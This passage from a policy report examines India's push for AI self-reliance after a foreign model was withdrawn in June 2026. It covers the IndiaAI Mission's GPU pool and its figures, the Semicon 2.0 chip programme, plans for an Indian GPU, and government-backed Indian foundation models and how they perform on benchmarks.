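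The order most likely gave an existing exercise a new justification and perhaps some urgency. It may also have changed the questions NITI Aayog had to answer, since a review of gaps in India's AI strategy would almost certainly have to cover the loss of a foreign model two days earlier. Without the terms of reference, it is hard to say how much changed.

The reported plan for more data centres in India does not quite fit its justification. They would keep data and processing in the country, which is useful for privacy and for Indian regulators, but they would not have helped in June. The retelling does not distinguish between the two aims.

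### Self-reliance before June

Indian officials had been talking about self-reliance in AI for years. In its March 2024 announcement, the Cabinet said the mission would "ensure the tech sovereignty of India" but did not define the term.

NITI Aayog had also recommended a larger mission before it was asked to review the strategy in June. According to Outlook Business, NITI Aayog's September 2025 report centred on scaling up the IndiaAI Mission, with a shared pool of GPUs, language models tuned for India and a national platform for anonymised data. Debjani Ghosh, a distinguished fellow at NITI Aayog, advised on *Democratising Access to AI Infrastructure*, a December 2025 white paper from the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser. That same month, Amitabh Kant, a former chief executive of NITI Aayog, made much the same case as Karandikar later would, in stronger terms. He said that India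 must urgently build sovereign AI or risk depending on foreign technology firms (Lokmat Times, *Amitabh Kant warns India risks falling behind without sovereign AI infrastructure*, 2025).

Their reasons mostly differed from the one that became prominent in June. Kant complained that foreign firms were using Indian data to strengthen their own models. Jain and Thakur, who wrote a white paper on Indian foundation models for the Principal Scientific Adviser's office after the February summit, call such models "a strategic priority". They worry mainly that foreign models represent Indian languages and cultures poorly, and that those models' biases spread to everything people build on them. They mention resilience and technological autonomy, but as general benefits. The paper carries a notice that its views are not formal policy.

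A government that wants a model with better Hindi or Tamil can adapt a foreign open-weight model, pay a foreign company to improve its product, or train its own. Paying a foreign company does not help if the government wants a model that Washington cannot switch off. The June order therefore gave officials a reason for self-reliance that rules out one of the cheaper options, which is probably its most important effect on the debate. The worry was not entirely new, since MeitY had earlier raised proposed US limits on chips with the national security adviser's office. But those limits concerned hardware, and the white paper's case for Indian models did not depend on anyone withdrawing foreign ones.

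Officials also had not treated sovereignty as the overriding goal. Takshashila Institution counted 11 mentions of AI in the finance minister's speech on the 2026–27 budget, all concerning uses such as farming, education and accessibility. India Budget's *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India*, part of the government's Economic Survey, observed that frontier development was becoming more expensive and favoured a small set of firms. The government also halved its AI ministry's funding request for the mission in the same season, so it was not acting as though a foreign cut-off was imminent.

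### Karandikar's influence

Karandikar's remark of 18 June cannot have started the review, because the Economic Times had reported the review three days earlier. He also had little time to start it by other means, since he left his previous post on 18 May, less than four weeks before the order. Vaishnaw had announced the second phase of the mission while Karandikar was still running the Department of Science and Technology. Karandikar may have argued for self-reliance inside the government in that job, but nothing published shows that he shaped this plan.

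The government more likely influenced Karandikar than the other way round. By 18 June it had reportedly asked NITI Aayog, of which he is a member, to look for gaps in India's AI strategy. That may explain why he was so cautious about whether the mission needed to do more, since a member would not normally announce the findings of a review that had just begun.

The interview and the review came from the same small institution in the same week, so they are not two independent signs that India's experts had concluded the country must become self-reliant. The institution had been asking for a larger mission since 2025 and was always likely to find gaps.

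Whether Karandikar leads the review, or works on it at all, is not public. His background would make him an obvious choice, but NITI Aayog has six other full-time members, and he did not mention the review in the remarks PTI quotes.

### June to December 2026

As of early December 2026, NITI Aayog has published no recommendations from the review. The Cabinet has not approved a second phase of the IndiaAI Mission, and the mission's outlay is the same as in 2024. NITI Aayog may have advised ministers privately, which is a normal part of its work, but any such advice has not yet produced a publicly identifiable programme.

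Ministers' statements that summer were mostly about the existing mission. Vaishnaw said in July that India would add computing capacity, according to Times of Oman's *India to Augment AI Compute Capacity, Says Ashwini Vaishnaw* (2026). On 22 July he told Parliament that the government had selected 20 proposals for Indian models and supported 237 projects with subsidised compute, as *IndiaAI Mission* (2026) reports. The government repeated these totals two weeks later, and *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) presents them as strengthening "technological self-reliance". The wording suited the mood after June, but most of the work began earlier. The summer's largest new commitment was to chips. The Cabinet approved ₹1.27 lakh crore for Semicon 2.0, the second phase of the semiconductor programme, according to Business Today's *Cabinet approves Semicon 2.0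 with budget outlay of ₹1.27 lakh crore* (2026).

A proposal for a National Frontier AI and Compute Fund of ₹20,000 crore, nearly twice the mission's outlay, appeared in September. The Hindi newspaper Jagran (2026) mentions it in a report on Punjab's claim to a share of the money. K.B.S. Sidhu, a former senior official, wrote to Vaishnaw asking him to set six standards of accountability for the fund. He wanted the government to publish every quarter how much of India's existing AI compute was in use, and he urged Punjab to submit projects without waiting for the fund's rules. If the government creates the fund, it would be the clearest sign that the June plan had led to something, although no public document links the fund to NITI Aayog's review.

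The figure warrants some scepticism. A junior minister, Chandrasekhar, once promised the same sum, according to the headline of Inc42's *Govt To Double IndiaAI Mission’s Outlay To INR 20,000 Cr*, but the outlay did not double. When companies asked for a doubling in September 2025, a senior official told Das and Aryan (*Push for more AI funds*, 2025) that MeitY had received no such proposal and was not considering one. The mission's spending record also suggests that a larger fund would not by itself produce much more AI infrastructure.

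Vaishnaw's announcements of 8 October were smaller but more practical. In Business Standard's *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days* (2026), he said the government had invited bids to supply another 10,000 GPUs, of which it would take 3,000 directly for its own use. It would also guarantee usage for up to five years, in phases, so that companies could be confident of earning back what they spent on the chips. (The consultation paper on AI regulation in that headline, which is now late according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026), is a separate exercise.)

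Of the government's steps, these are the closest to what the Economic Times described in June. The first aim in that story was government use, and reserving 3,000 GPUs for the state would give it some capacity it does not have to share with start-ups. The usage guarantee may matter more than the number of chips, because it commits the government to years of demand. But MeitY could take both steps under the existing mission, and it had invited bids for up to 15,000 GPUs earlier in the year, so neither step is good evidence that the government changed course after the US order.

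Earlier in 2026, MeitY also set up the Artificial Intelligence Governance and Economic Group, a body that coordinates AI policy across ministries and regulators. Its work overlaps with that of NITI Aayog, which is supposed to settle issues that involve several departments. It is not clear which body would carry a second phase through the government.

In mid-October, Business Today's *India invested just $15 billion in AI against $757 billion in US* (2026) still gave the mission's size as ₹10,371 crore. In November, Vaishnaw said he wanted India to become the world's capital of AI applications, though he added that the government was finalising a roadmap for an Indian GPU (Open Magazine's *India Aims to Become Global AI Application Capital, Says Ashwini Vaishnaw*). He and other officials were saying similar things at the start of the year.

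The next obvious opportunity for new funding is the 2027–28 budget, which the finance minister would normally present in February. Hindustan Times' *Nasscom seeks AI transformation scheme for IT firms in Budget 2027-28* (2026) reports that Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's trade association, wants the budget to include an "AI Services Transformation and Innovation Scheme" for an initial three years. Nasscom is concerned that AI is changing what clients want from Indian IT companies and how those companies charge for it. The scheme would compete for the same money as an effort to protect India from being cut off from foreign AI, and IT companies can probably serve their clients perfectly well with American models as long as they have access to them.

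## Chips and computing capacity

Karandikar said that India lacked "semiconductor chips or platforms" but was catching up. His remark covers several industries, and India's position varies a great deal among them. Indian companies own large data centres and install GPUs about as fast as foreign suppliers deliver them. But nobody in India manufactures GPUs, and the country's first commercial plant for silicon chips is not due to open until 2028.

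### From design to electricity

India uses American GPU designs. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) lists Nvidia, Intel, AMD, Google and Amazon's cloud business as the makers of the chips in the government's shared pool. The US government could stop these companies' sales to India with an ordinary export control, as it has done with China since 2022. India has many chip designers, and PIB's *Cabinet briefing* (2026), a set of government slides from July, states that "2 nm chips are now designed in India". The slide names no chip or company, and most likely refers to work by engineers in the Indian offices of foreign firms, which own the resulting designs. The software that designers use also comes mainly from US companies.

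Nvidia designs its chips and relies on other companies' fabrication plants, or fabs, to make them. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips. MeitY told Parliament in March that GPUs "are primarily manufactured in one country", according to TelecomTalk's *Over 38,000 GPUs Onboarded on AI Compute Portal Under IndiaAI Mission*. The ministry did not name the country but presumably meant Taiwan. Taiwan's government or a war there could halt this supply. The US government could too, because its export rules cover many chips that foreign fabs make with American technology.

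The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips placed beside it to supply data quickly enough. Two South Korean companies, SK hynix and Samsung, and the American company Micron make nearly all of it. Indian AI companies are struggling to secure memory as well as GPUs and power, according to Business Standard's *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026). Micron began commercial production at a plant in India on 28 February 2026, but the plant packages memory chips and does not fabricate them.

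India has made its most visible progress in packaging, which means mounting finished chips in a protective case, connecting them and testing them. Nine of the twelve government-approved semiconductor plants are packaging units, and by July 2026 three companies (Micron, Kaynes and CG Semi) were in commercial production, according to PMIndia's *Cabinet approves Semicon 2.0*. The official description of their markets mentions appliances, cars, telecoms and aerospace, but not AI processors. Packaging an AI processor is much harder than packaging a chip for a washing machine, because the processor and its memory have to share a base with a very large number of tiny connections.

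Some servers are assembled in India. Nvidia describes a line that Netweb, an Indian company, manufactures locally, with four Nvidia GPUs and two Nvidia general-purpose processors in each machine. Netweb could not build these machines without Nvidia's chips. The dependence extends to the cables and switches that connect servers. Sarvam uses Nvidia's networking, datasets and cloud functions as well as its GPUs and software, according to Nvidia's marketing article *Sarvam Brings Sovereign AI to 1.4 Billion People*.

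India has much more control over its data centres. Suppliers to the shared pool include the Indian companies Jio Platforms, Tata Communications and Yotta. A foreign government could deprive them of new equipment but could not order them to switch off what they have. Electricity comes from India's own grid, but companies in India compete for it. Business Standard warns that larger companies may lock up data centre space and power even if chips become easier to buy.

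### How the shared pool works

The IndiaAI Mission fills its pool by inviting companies to bid an hourly rental price for each type of chip. The lowest bidder joins the pool first, and others can join if they match that price, according to a draft press release from a government agency, NeGD (2025). Each type of chip therefore has one price, whichever company supplies it. Approval lasts 36 months.

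The government told the upper house of Parliament that one GPU cost ₹115 an hour on average (Rajya Sabha, 2025). Nvidia's H100, the most common chip in the pool, costs around ₹140 an hour. A subsidy of up to 40% lowers the price for users, and IANS (2026) reports a rate of about ₹65 an hour.

These prices are low by international standards. According to a 2026 policy brief from the Indian Institute of Science's Centre for Society and Policy, international cloud companies usually charge ₹325–363 an hour for an A100, the model before the H100. Amazon's cloud business, one of those companies, helped fund the project behind the brief, so there was no obvious motive to present the pool favourably.

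Start-ups, small businesses, students, researchers and government bodies can apply. They register on a portal, upload proof of eligibility and submit a short proposal with a list of what they need. An unsubsidised request for up to 50 GPUs and 5,000 GPU-hours, enough to run all 50 for about four days, goes through a quick check. Established researchers are approved automatically if GPUs are available, while students need their institution's endorsement and start-ups need clearance from a MeitY centre. A committee reviews every larger request and every request for a subsidy. It judges the project's clarity, national importance and social benefit, and the team's experience.

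The government decided to cover the whole compute bill for developers of foundation models, according to Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups*, and left the subsidy for other work, such as running finished models, at 40%. This choice is debatable for self-reliance, because a hospital that loses access to Claude needs machines to run a substitute, and training another Indian model would not provide them.

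Government bodies were the largest group of users in March 2026, with 78 of the 190 approved projects. Start-ups and small businesses had 76 between them, and academics and students had the other 36.

### A shortage and a surplus

In October 2026 a senior official told Business Standard that there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now". The government was therefore likely to encourage the pool's suppliers to rent out their GPUs worldwide, at commercial rates, until Indian demand grew. Two weeks later the newspaper reported that Indian companies could not get GPUs quickly enough. Sheetal Lalwani, a co-founder of the payments company Juspay, said he wanted to spend more on GPUs but faced a wait of three to six months. Gokul N A, who founded a robotics company, described teams waiting three or four months for a single card.

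Both accounts may be accurate, because Lalwani and Gokul were trying to buy GPUs, whereas the official was talking about renting them. A robotics company may need a chip inside its machine, which rented server time cannot replace. Juspay is an established company that wants hardware under its own control, while the pool mainly serves start-ups, researchers and the state. The approval process may also put people off, though there is little evidence either way.

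Renting the pool to foreigners makes commercial sense, since an idle GPU loses value every month, but it is a little odd in a programme meant to secure India's own supply. If another model went offline, Indian users who needed a substitute would find some of the machines committed to customers abroad. The government could require suppliers to give Indian users priority in an emergency, but officials have not mentioned such a condition.

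MeitY's five-year usage guarantee for the next 10,000 GPUs could be expensive. The ministry will buy GPU time from the winning bidders and pass it on to users as they apply. Running all 10,000 GPUs nonstop for five years would use 438 million GPU-hours and cost about ₹5,000 crore at the pool's average price, more than the mission's entire compute budget of ₹4,563 crore. Users would pay back some of the cost, but the government presumably plans to guarantee much less than full use, at least until it has new money.

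### Counting the GPUs

Officials and journalists give several totals for the pool but do not all count the same thing. The June 2025 figures come from Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt’s IndiaAI Mission*.

| Date | Number | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 14,517 | Offered by bidders at the lowest price | Rajya Sabha |
| June 2025 | 34,333 | Approved in the first two rounds | Outlook Business |
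| June 2025 | About 17,300 | Installed | Outlook Business |
| November 2025 | 22,754 | Allocated to users | Centre for Society and Policy |
| March 2026 | 38,231 | "Onboarded" to the pool | IANS |

In June 2025 companies had installed about half of the GPUs the government had approved. "Onboarded" may likewise include GPUs that suppliers have promised but not yet switched on, so 38,231 is best read as an upper limit on the number in operation at that date.

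Larger figures are mostly plans. In February the government promised another 20,000 GPUs, which would bring the total to 58,000 (Elets eGov). MeitY has reportedly expanded the pool from 38,000 to 62,000, but in October its officials still said they would add 10,000 GPUs. The March count remains the safest to use.

Nvidia dominates the pool. In the first round, the government approved companies to supply 18,693 GPUs, 77% of which were Nvidia H100s (12,896) or the later H200s (1,480). The third round added 1,050 of Google's Trillium TPUs, according to ICAI's *IndiaAI Mission Accelerates AI Infrastructure with 3,850 GPU and TPU Boost*. TPUs are AI chips with a different design from GPUs, so the official "GPU" count is slightly imprecise. The TPUs give India a second supplier if Nvidia has a production problem, but they don't protect it from US government restrictions, since Google is also American.

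The government told Parliament in August that it had also ordered its own AI system, of about 1.1 exaflops, for a state data centre at Shastri Park in Delhi (*Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects*). One exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second. An H100 performs about a thousandth of that at the 16-bit precision common in training, so the new system would match roughly 1,100 H100s, or about half as many if the government's figure is for 8-bit performance. Either way, it equals a few per cent of the shared pool. If the two figures use the same precision, it would still be about 2.7 times as powerful as AIRAWAT and PARAM Siddhi-AI, linked machines with a combined 410 petaflops that the Centre for Society and Policy describes as India's flagship for AI.

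### What 93.18 lakh GPU-hours would mean

In the August reply, the government also said it had sanctioned 93.18 lakh GPU-hours (9.318 million) for 237 projects, the same figure it had given in *IndiaAI Mission* on 22 July. A pool of 38,000 GPUs running nonstop provides 912,000 GPU-hours a day, so it would provide the full amount in about ten days. Since the pool had been open for more than a year, this seems to suggest that it was almost unused.

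That conclusion would be wrong, because the GPU-hours reported for all 237 projects cannot cover everything. Sarvam alone received 4,096 H100s for six months, according to Outlook Business' *Sarvam AI to Open‑Source IndiaAI Mission’s Foundational LLMs*. If they ran continuously, that comes to about 179 lakh GPU-hours, nearly twice the reported total. The project's cost of ₹246.71 crore supports the calculation, since it works out at about ₹138 per GPU-hour, almost exactly the pool's price for an H100.

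The subsidy figures support the same conclusion. IndiaAI's *Number of Our Users*, an undated page on the official portal, puts the total subsidy allocated at ₹1,325.87 crore. Spread over 93.18 lakh hours, that would be more than ₹1,400 an hour, about ten times the full hourly price of an H100.

Most likely, the 93.18 lakh hours went to ordinary projects, and the government counts the developers of foundation models separately. Each of the 237 projects would then have received about 39,000 GPU-hours on average, or 55 GPUs for a month, which is a reasonable amount for a start-up or a university group. The figure may also contain an error, such as "lakh" written for "million". At the H100 price, 93.18 million hours would cost about ₹1,300 crore, close to the subsidy on the portal. This may be a coincidence, and the government would have had to pay in full for nearly all of those hours.

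The subsidy gives a better idea of how much compute the government has awarded. If every chip-hour cost ₹140 and the government paid all of it, ₹1,325.87 crore would buy about 100 days of the pool's full capacity. If the government paid only 40%, the same subsidy would support about 260 days. More expensive chips would lower both numbers. The government has therefore probably awarded between three and nine months of full capacity, which is a respectable amount for a new programme. It is harder to tell how much of this people have used.

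### The pool beside one private order

In August Yotta, the company that supplied Sarvam's GPUs, agreed to a much larger purchase from Nvidia. According to Business Standard's *Yotta to order 50K Nvidia Vera Rubin GPUs* (2026), the order covers 50,000 Vera Rubin GPUs and 45,000 GB300s, which were then the latest Nvidia offered. The total of 95,000 GPUs is about two and a half times the size of the whole government pool, and each GPU is far more powerful than an H100.

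Yotta's order is roughly the scale at which companies now build for frontier AI, although the GPUs are not yet running and may not all go to one site. Comparing GPU counts also overstates the pool's capacity to train frontier models, because its GPUs are spread across 14 or 15 companies. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of GPUs in one place on a fast network, because the chips constantly exchange results. Sarvam's 4,096 GPUs were the mission's largest single allocation at the time, equal to about 4% of Yotta's order.

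Running existing models is easier, since separate groups of machines can serve different users. The pool is therefore more useful for keeping AI available to hospitals and ministries during another shutdown than the comparison with a frontier cluster suggests.

Free Press Journal's *Indian Firm AM Intelligence Places Order For 9,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin* reports that AM Intelligence, another Indian company, has placed a binding order for about 9,000 Vera Rubin systems for a data centre in Hyderabad, with delivery in early 2027. These purchases are the best evidence that India is catching up in computing capacity, but they depend entirely on Nvidia being willing to deliver the systems and the US government allowing it to.

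### Semicon 2.0

The government is addressing that dependence mainly through its semiconductor programme. The first phase began in 2021 with ₹76,000 crore, according to *Semicon India 1.0 vs 2.0* (Goel, 2026). The Cabinet approved the second phase on 15 July 2026 with ₹1,27,500 crore, about twelve times the budget of the IndiaAI Mission.

The programme's six focus areas are chip design, the machines and materials that fabs need, more fabs, more advanced packaging, research, and the training of engineers. The Cabinet expects the programme to attract about ₹4 lakh crore of investment. These areas make sense if the aim is to build a general chip industry, because a fab without local engineers or suppliers would depend on imports for almost everything. Relatively little of the announcement concerns AI chips.

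The first fab, which Tata Electronics is building at Dholera in Gujarat, should open in 2028. It will cost ₹91,526 crore and process 50,000 wafers a month, making chips in the range of 28 to 110 nanometres. (India already has a small state laboratory in Mohali, where university students have their designs made, as Times of Oman notes.)

The India Semiconductor Mission, the agency in charge, requires companies that want to build another silicon fab to invest at least ₹20,000 crore, install capacity for 40,000 wafers a month, and own or license a process that already works in production. The government will pay 40% of eligible capital costs, alongside the company's own spending. For a second fab as expensive as Tata's, that could come to about ₹36,600 crore. Three such plants would use nearly all of the Semicon 2.0 budget, and a leading-edge fab would cost more than Tata's.

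The licensing condition makes failure less likely, since a company cannot take public money to experiment with a process that nobody has made work. But it may also limit self-reliance, because an Indian company without its own process will have to license one from abroad, and the licensor's government may then have a say over what the fab makes.

### Why AI chips need finer processes

The nanometre figure for a chipmaking process once described a physical dimension of its transistors, the switches that do the calculating. The figure is now closer to a brand name, but a smaller number still means smaller transistors, so more fit on a chip and each uses less energy when it switches.

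Transistor density matters a great deal for AI because a GPU does a huge number of simple multiplications at once, and each multiplying circuit takes up space. A manufacturer cannot simply make the chip bigger, because the machines that print circuits can expose only about 850 square millimetres at a time. Nvidia's largest GPU on a 28-nanometre process, from 2015, had 8 billion transistors. The H100, which TSMC makes on a process in the 5-nanometre class, has 80 billion on a chip about a third larger.

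An Indian company could make a 28-nanometre AI chip that might work well enough in a camera or a small device running a modest model. It would be a poor choice for a data centre, because matching one modern GPU would take many such chips, much more electricity and extra time to pass data between them. Power is already scarce for India's AI companies.

The Dholera fab cannot make replacements for the GPUs in Yotta's data centres, but it will still be useful. Cars, appliances, telecoms equipment and the supporting parts of servers all use chips in its range, and a foreign embargo on those chips could do India a great deal of damage.

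### The proposed Indian GPU

S. Krishnan, the secretary of MeitY, said on 4 November that the government intended to develop an Indian GPU under the semiconductor programme. He estimated that it would take about 24 months (Tom's Hardware), which would mean late 2028. Two days later Vaishnaw told reporters that the roadmap was still being finalised (Open Magazine), so the estimate is not based on a published plan.

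The government also wants to commercialise SHAKTI and VEGA, two families of Indian general-purpose processors. Such processors run a computer's operating system and coordinate its work, but they cannot replace GPUs. AI servers need both, so SHAKTI or VEGA could eventually be used alongside GPUs if they became fast enough. Both families use RISC-V, an open standard for a processor's basic instructions. Anyone can build on RISC-V without paying a foreign company for a licence, which removes one source of dependence. India's supercomputing programme has separately begun projects to design RISC-V GPUs and other accelerators, which may give Krishnan's plan a starting point.

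In their reported remarks, Krishnan and Vaishnaw have not said where the GPU would be made. The Dholera fab is not due to open until 2028 and will not go below 28 nanometres, so a GPU meant to compete in data centres would almost certainly be made abroad, most likely by TSMC. Indian start-ups already use foreign fabs. By March 2026 they had sent 16 designs abroad under a government scheme, and TSMC and other foreign fabs made the seven successful chips in the official factsheet.

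An Indian GPU made by TSMC would be worth having because India would own the design, could adapt it and would no longer depend on Nvidia's prices or waiting lists. But an embargo could still cut off the supply, because the US government could press TSMC to stop making the chip. After two years of government effort, India would still depend on a foreign supplier, in Taiwan instead of California, and the memory would probably still come from South Korea or the US.

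The money available for design has also been small. The existing scheme pays half of a project's costs, up to ₹15 crore (less than $2 million) per application. That may be enough for a start-up designing chips for electricity meters, but a large GPU on an advanced process costs far more to design, so the government would have to fund this one on quite different terms.

### Is India catching up?

By June 2026 Karandikar had some grounds for his optimism. The government had planned in 2024 to provide 10,000 GPUs and had since brought more than 38,000 into the pool. Two packaging plants had started commercial production that year. The third plant, the approval of Semicon 2.0 and Yotta's order all came in the ten weeks after he spoke, and each strengthens his case somewhat.

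The most advanced process at India's first commercial fab will be 28 nanometres, which TSMC began using for volume production in 2011, about 17 years before the fab opens. TSMC and its rivals have since moved on several generations and will advance further by 2028. The doubts Kumar expressed to Business Today about advanced manufacturing in India are consistent with this record.

Rajeev Chandrasekhar, a former junior minister at MeitY, makes a different criticism. He argues in Business Today's *India’s semiconductor strategy needs to move beyond chip packaging, says Rajeev Chandrasekhar* (2026) that India should now try to capture more of the value in chip technology. He is more hopeful than Kumar about what India could do next, but his argument suggests that packaging plants have not yet brought the country close to the leaders.

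The government replies that 28 nanometres is only the beginning. In the Semicon 2.0 announcement, it says research will now focus on "more advanced nodes", in collaboration with centres in India and abroad. Starting at 28 nanometres is reasonable, since a country without an experienced fab workforce would probably fail if it started at the leading edge. But the announcement sets no target process or date, and the published terms for new fabs do not require a finer process than Dholera's. Under the scheme, projects should preferably last no more than six years. A company that applied when the government began accepting fab proposals in November 2026 and took the full six years would finish at the end of 2032.

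## Indian AI models and their use in public services

In June Karandikar told PTI that the IndiaAI Mission had supported at least 12 start-ups developing foundation models. Several of them have now released models. Indian organisations hold the weights, so the US government cannot switch these models off as it did Fable 5, but the models may not be able to do Fable 5's work.

### How a developer gets support

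On 30 January 2025 the mission invited start-ups, researchers and private companies to propose models trained on Indian datasets. A panel of experts assessed each team's capability, approach, milestones and intended uses, and whether the project could grow and support itself financially. Successful teams first receive grants or compute credits, in instalments tied to milestones, and later funding in exchange for shares, according to IndiaAI, the government division that runs the mission.

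IndiaAI received 506 proposals. It chose four teams in the spring of 2025 and eight more in September, when the government announced awards of about ₹1,500 crore. Business Today (2025) reported that ₹989 crore of this went to BharatGen, a group of public universities led by IIT Bombay. That award equals half the budget of the mission's innovation centre. BharatGen started with funding from Karandikar's former department.

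Developers keep the intellectual property in government-backed models, a junior minister told Parliament in August (*Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects*). But Abhishek Singh of MeitY promised in early 2025 that the government would "retain full autonomy" to use these models for the public good, while their developers sold them commercially (Outlook Business' *Govt Will Have Full Autonomy To Use Models Backed By IndiaAI Mission*). If the contracts match his description, this right is the most valuable protection against a cut-off that the state gets from its support, because a ministry could keep running a model after its developer failed or was bought by a foreign company.

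Sarvam also gave the government compulsorily convertible debentures, which are loans that must turn into shares, in exchange for compute. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* put the expected holding at 1–2% of a company that investors valued at about $1.5 billion. The compute cost ₹247 crore (roughly $26 million), about 1.7% of that valuation, so the government seems to be getting about what a private investor would have got for the same money. A holding of that size gives it almost no control over the company, whose other investors include American venture capital firms.

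Soket, a Bengaluru start-up with 20 people, spent two years looking for venture capital, but most investors preferred applications to foundation models, according to the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN's *印度政府2700万重金支持 Soket本土AI模型突围* (2026). The IndiaAI Mission then led a $27 million funding round, about $21 million of it in computing and storage. Soket has no paying customers yet.

### Twelve developers, twenty models

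Officials have cited two figures, 12 and 20, that are easy to confuse. The four teams chosen in spring 2025 and the eight chosen in September make 12 developers, which fits Karandikar's "at least 12". Ministers gave Parliament the figure of 20 in July and August. It counts proposed models, and some developers are building more than one. Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026) reported in November that 12 start-ups were behind the 20 models. These figures do not suggest that the programme grew between June and November.

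Of the 20 models, 12 are large and eight are small. In July the government called the large ones "large language models" (*IndiaAI Mission*), and two weeks later it called them "large multimodal models", which handle images or sound as well as text. The change was probably loose wording, since the totals stayed the same.

"Start-up" is also a loose term, because the 12 include BharatGen and Tech Mahindra, a large IT company. Approval can come before a model exists. Officials told Business Standard that Gnani, Gan AI, Fractal, Tech Mahindra and Shodh AI would release language models over the next 12 to 15 months, although Gnani had already launched a speech model.

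### What the developers have built

Developers usually give a model's size as its number of parameters, or weights. They measure training data in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Most of the recent Indian models use a "mixture of experts" design, which activates only a small part of the model for each token. This needs much less computation than using the whole model, though the machine still needs enough memory to hold all of it.

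Training a model from scratch means starting with random weights. It is cheaper to further train another developer's open-weight model, as Sarvam did in 2025 when it built Sarvam-M on a model from the French company Mistral.

| Model | Developer | Released | Parameters (active per token) | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Param-1 | BharatGen | 2025 | 2.9 billion | From scratch, in Hindi and English |
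| Sarvam 30B | Sarvam | February 2026 | 32 billion (2.4 billion) | From scratch, 16 trillion tokens |
| Sarvam 105B | Sarvam | February 2026 | 106 billion (about 10 billion) | From scratch, 12 trillion tokens |
| Param2 | BharatGen | February 2026 | 17 billion (2.4 billion) | From scratch, English and 22 Indian languages |
| EKA-1 | Soket | November 2026 | 26.3 billion (3.6 billion) | From scratch, 6.5 trillion tokens |
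| Dhir 2B and 5B | ZenteiQ | November 2026 | About 2 billion and 5 billion | Method unclear |
| Chariot-1 | Chariot | November 2026 | Three sizes | From scratch |

**Sarvam** launched its two main models at the Delhi summit on 18 February. Its chief executive, Pratyush Kumar, said the company had built everything from scratch "with no data dependency" (Business Today's *Sarvam AI launches 30B and 105B open-source models* (2026)). That claim is overstated, because Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* reports that the company took some of its training prompts from open datasets. It wrote the answers itself and did all the training in India.

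Indian-language text made up more than 25% of the training data for BharatGen's first model, an unusually high share, according to *PARAM-1 BharatGen 2.9B Model* (2025). The model's successor, Param2, covers all 22 scheduled languages (those listed in India's constitution) and can call other software tools, according to the survey of the field in *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a paper on a small Tamil model.

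**Soket** announced EKA-1 on 3 November and had published its weights by the start of December (Evertiq's *Soket AI raises $27M seed round to build frontier AI from India* (2026)). Soket AI's *EKA-1 Technical Report* puts the final training run at about 794,000 GPU-hours on 896 Nvidia H100s, or about 37 days. At the public pool's price of ₹140 an hour, that would cost about ₹11 crore. The $21 million of support would pay for well over ten times as much computing, so most of it has presumably gone on experiments or remains for Soket's planned larger models. The company wants to release one with 120 billion parameters in early 2027.

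**ZenteiQ** released its two Dhir models on the same day as EKA-1. They can run offline on a mobile phone and cover English and ten Indian languages (Makhana Mornings' *India’s new AI models put language coverage and offline use in focus* (2026)). ZenteiQ's chief executive says they can run on GPUs and TPUs (IANS's *IndiaAI Mission releases 2 indigenous AI foundation models* (2026)). A model on a phone doesn't need a foreign supplier's permission or an Indian data centre, so it offers the most complete protection on this list for simple tasks.

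**Chariot** followed on 26 November with a language model and a speech generator. Its main innovation is a shared alphabet that represents 1,012 characters from 12 Indian scripts with 350 letters, so that what the model learns from one language helps it with others. The company reports that this improves performance in Indian languages by 5–8% with the same amount of computing (IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026)). IANS describes Chariot as one of the first four teams selected, but Business Standard's list from two weeks earlier includes Gan AI and not Chariot, so Chariot is probably Gan AI under a new name.

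Business Standard also lists Varya, a video generator. It is apparently the Avataar AI model that the government had already counted as launched in August, so it predates the other autumn releases.

Like Soket, Sarvam trained its models on Nvidia H100 chips, and Nvidia says its engineers helped Sarvam build the models. BharatGen used Nvidia's software for Param2 (CIO&Leader's *BharatGen Unveils 17B Parameter Sovereign Multilingual AI Model*).

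### "Up to 80 per cent" of the frontier

In November an official told Business Standard that some Indian models had reached up to 80% of the capacity of leading frontier models. The official did not name a model or a test, and "80% of the capacity" has no agreed meaning.

Someone could arrive at such a number from Sarvam's own results. The company compared Sarvam 105B with four larger models from the spring of 2025, including OpenAI's o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. On GPQA Diamond, which consists of graduate-level science questions, Sarvam scored 78.7% and the best of the four scored 82.8%, a ratio of 95%. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks a model to fix real software faults, Sarvam scored 45.0% against 68.1%, a ratio of 66%. On Humanity's Last Exam, which consists of very hard expert questions, it scored 11.2% against o4-mini's 14.3%. That ratio is 78%, very close to the official's figure,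 but both models got more than 85% of the questions wrong.

An average of such ratios would probably be around 80%, but it would compare Sarvam with models that Sarvam itself calls previous-generation and that were at least nine months old when Sarvam launched.

Independent testing was much less favourable. In April, Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026) gave the larger model 18 points and the smaller one 12 on its Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. If 18 points were 80% of the frontier, the best model in the world would have scored about 22. But gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model of similar size that OpenAI had released the previous August, scored 33 and was not considered a frontier model in April. The official's claim is therefore wrong on this index, unless another Indian model is far better than Sarvam's.

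The weakest results were in work that requires many steps. On a hard test of programming and operating a computer through typed commands, Sarvam 105B completed 1.5% of the tasks, while GLM-4.5-Air, a Chinese open-weight model of about the same size, completed 20.5%. But Sarvam 105B beat GLM-4.5-Air on the index's overall measure of agentic work (tasks a model carries out by itself using tools). It also activates slightly fewer parameters per token, so it should be a little cheaper to run.

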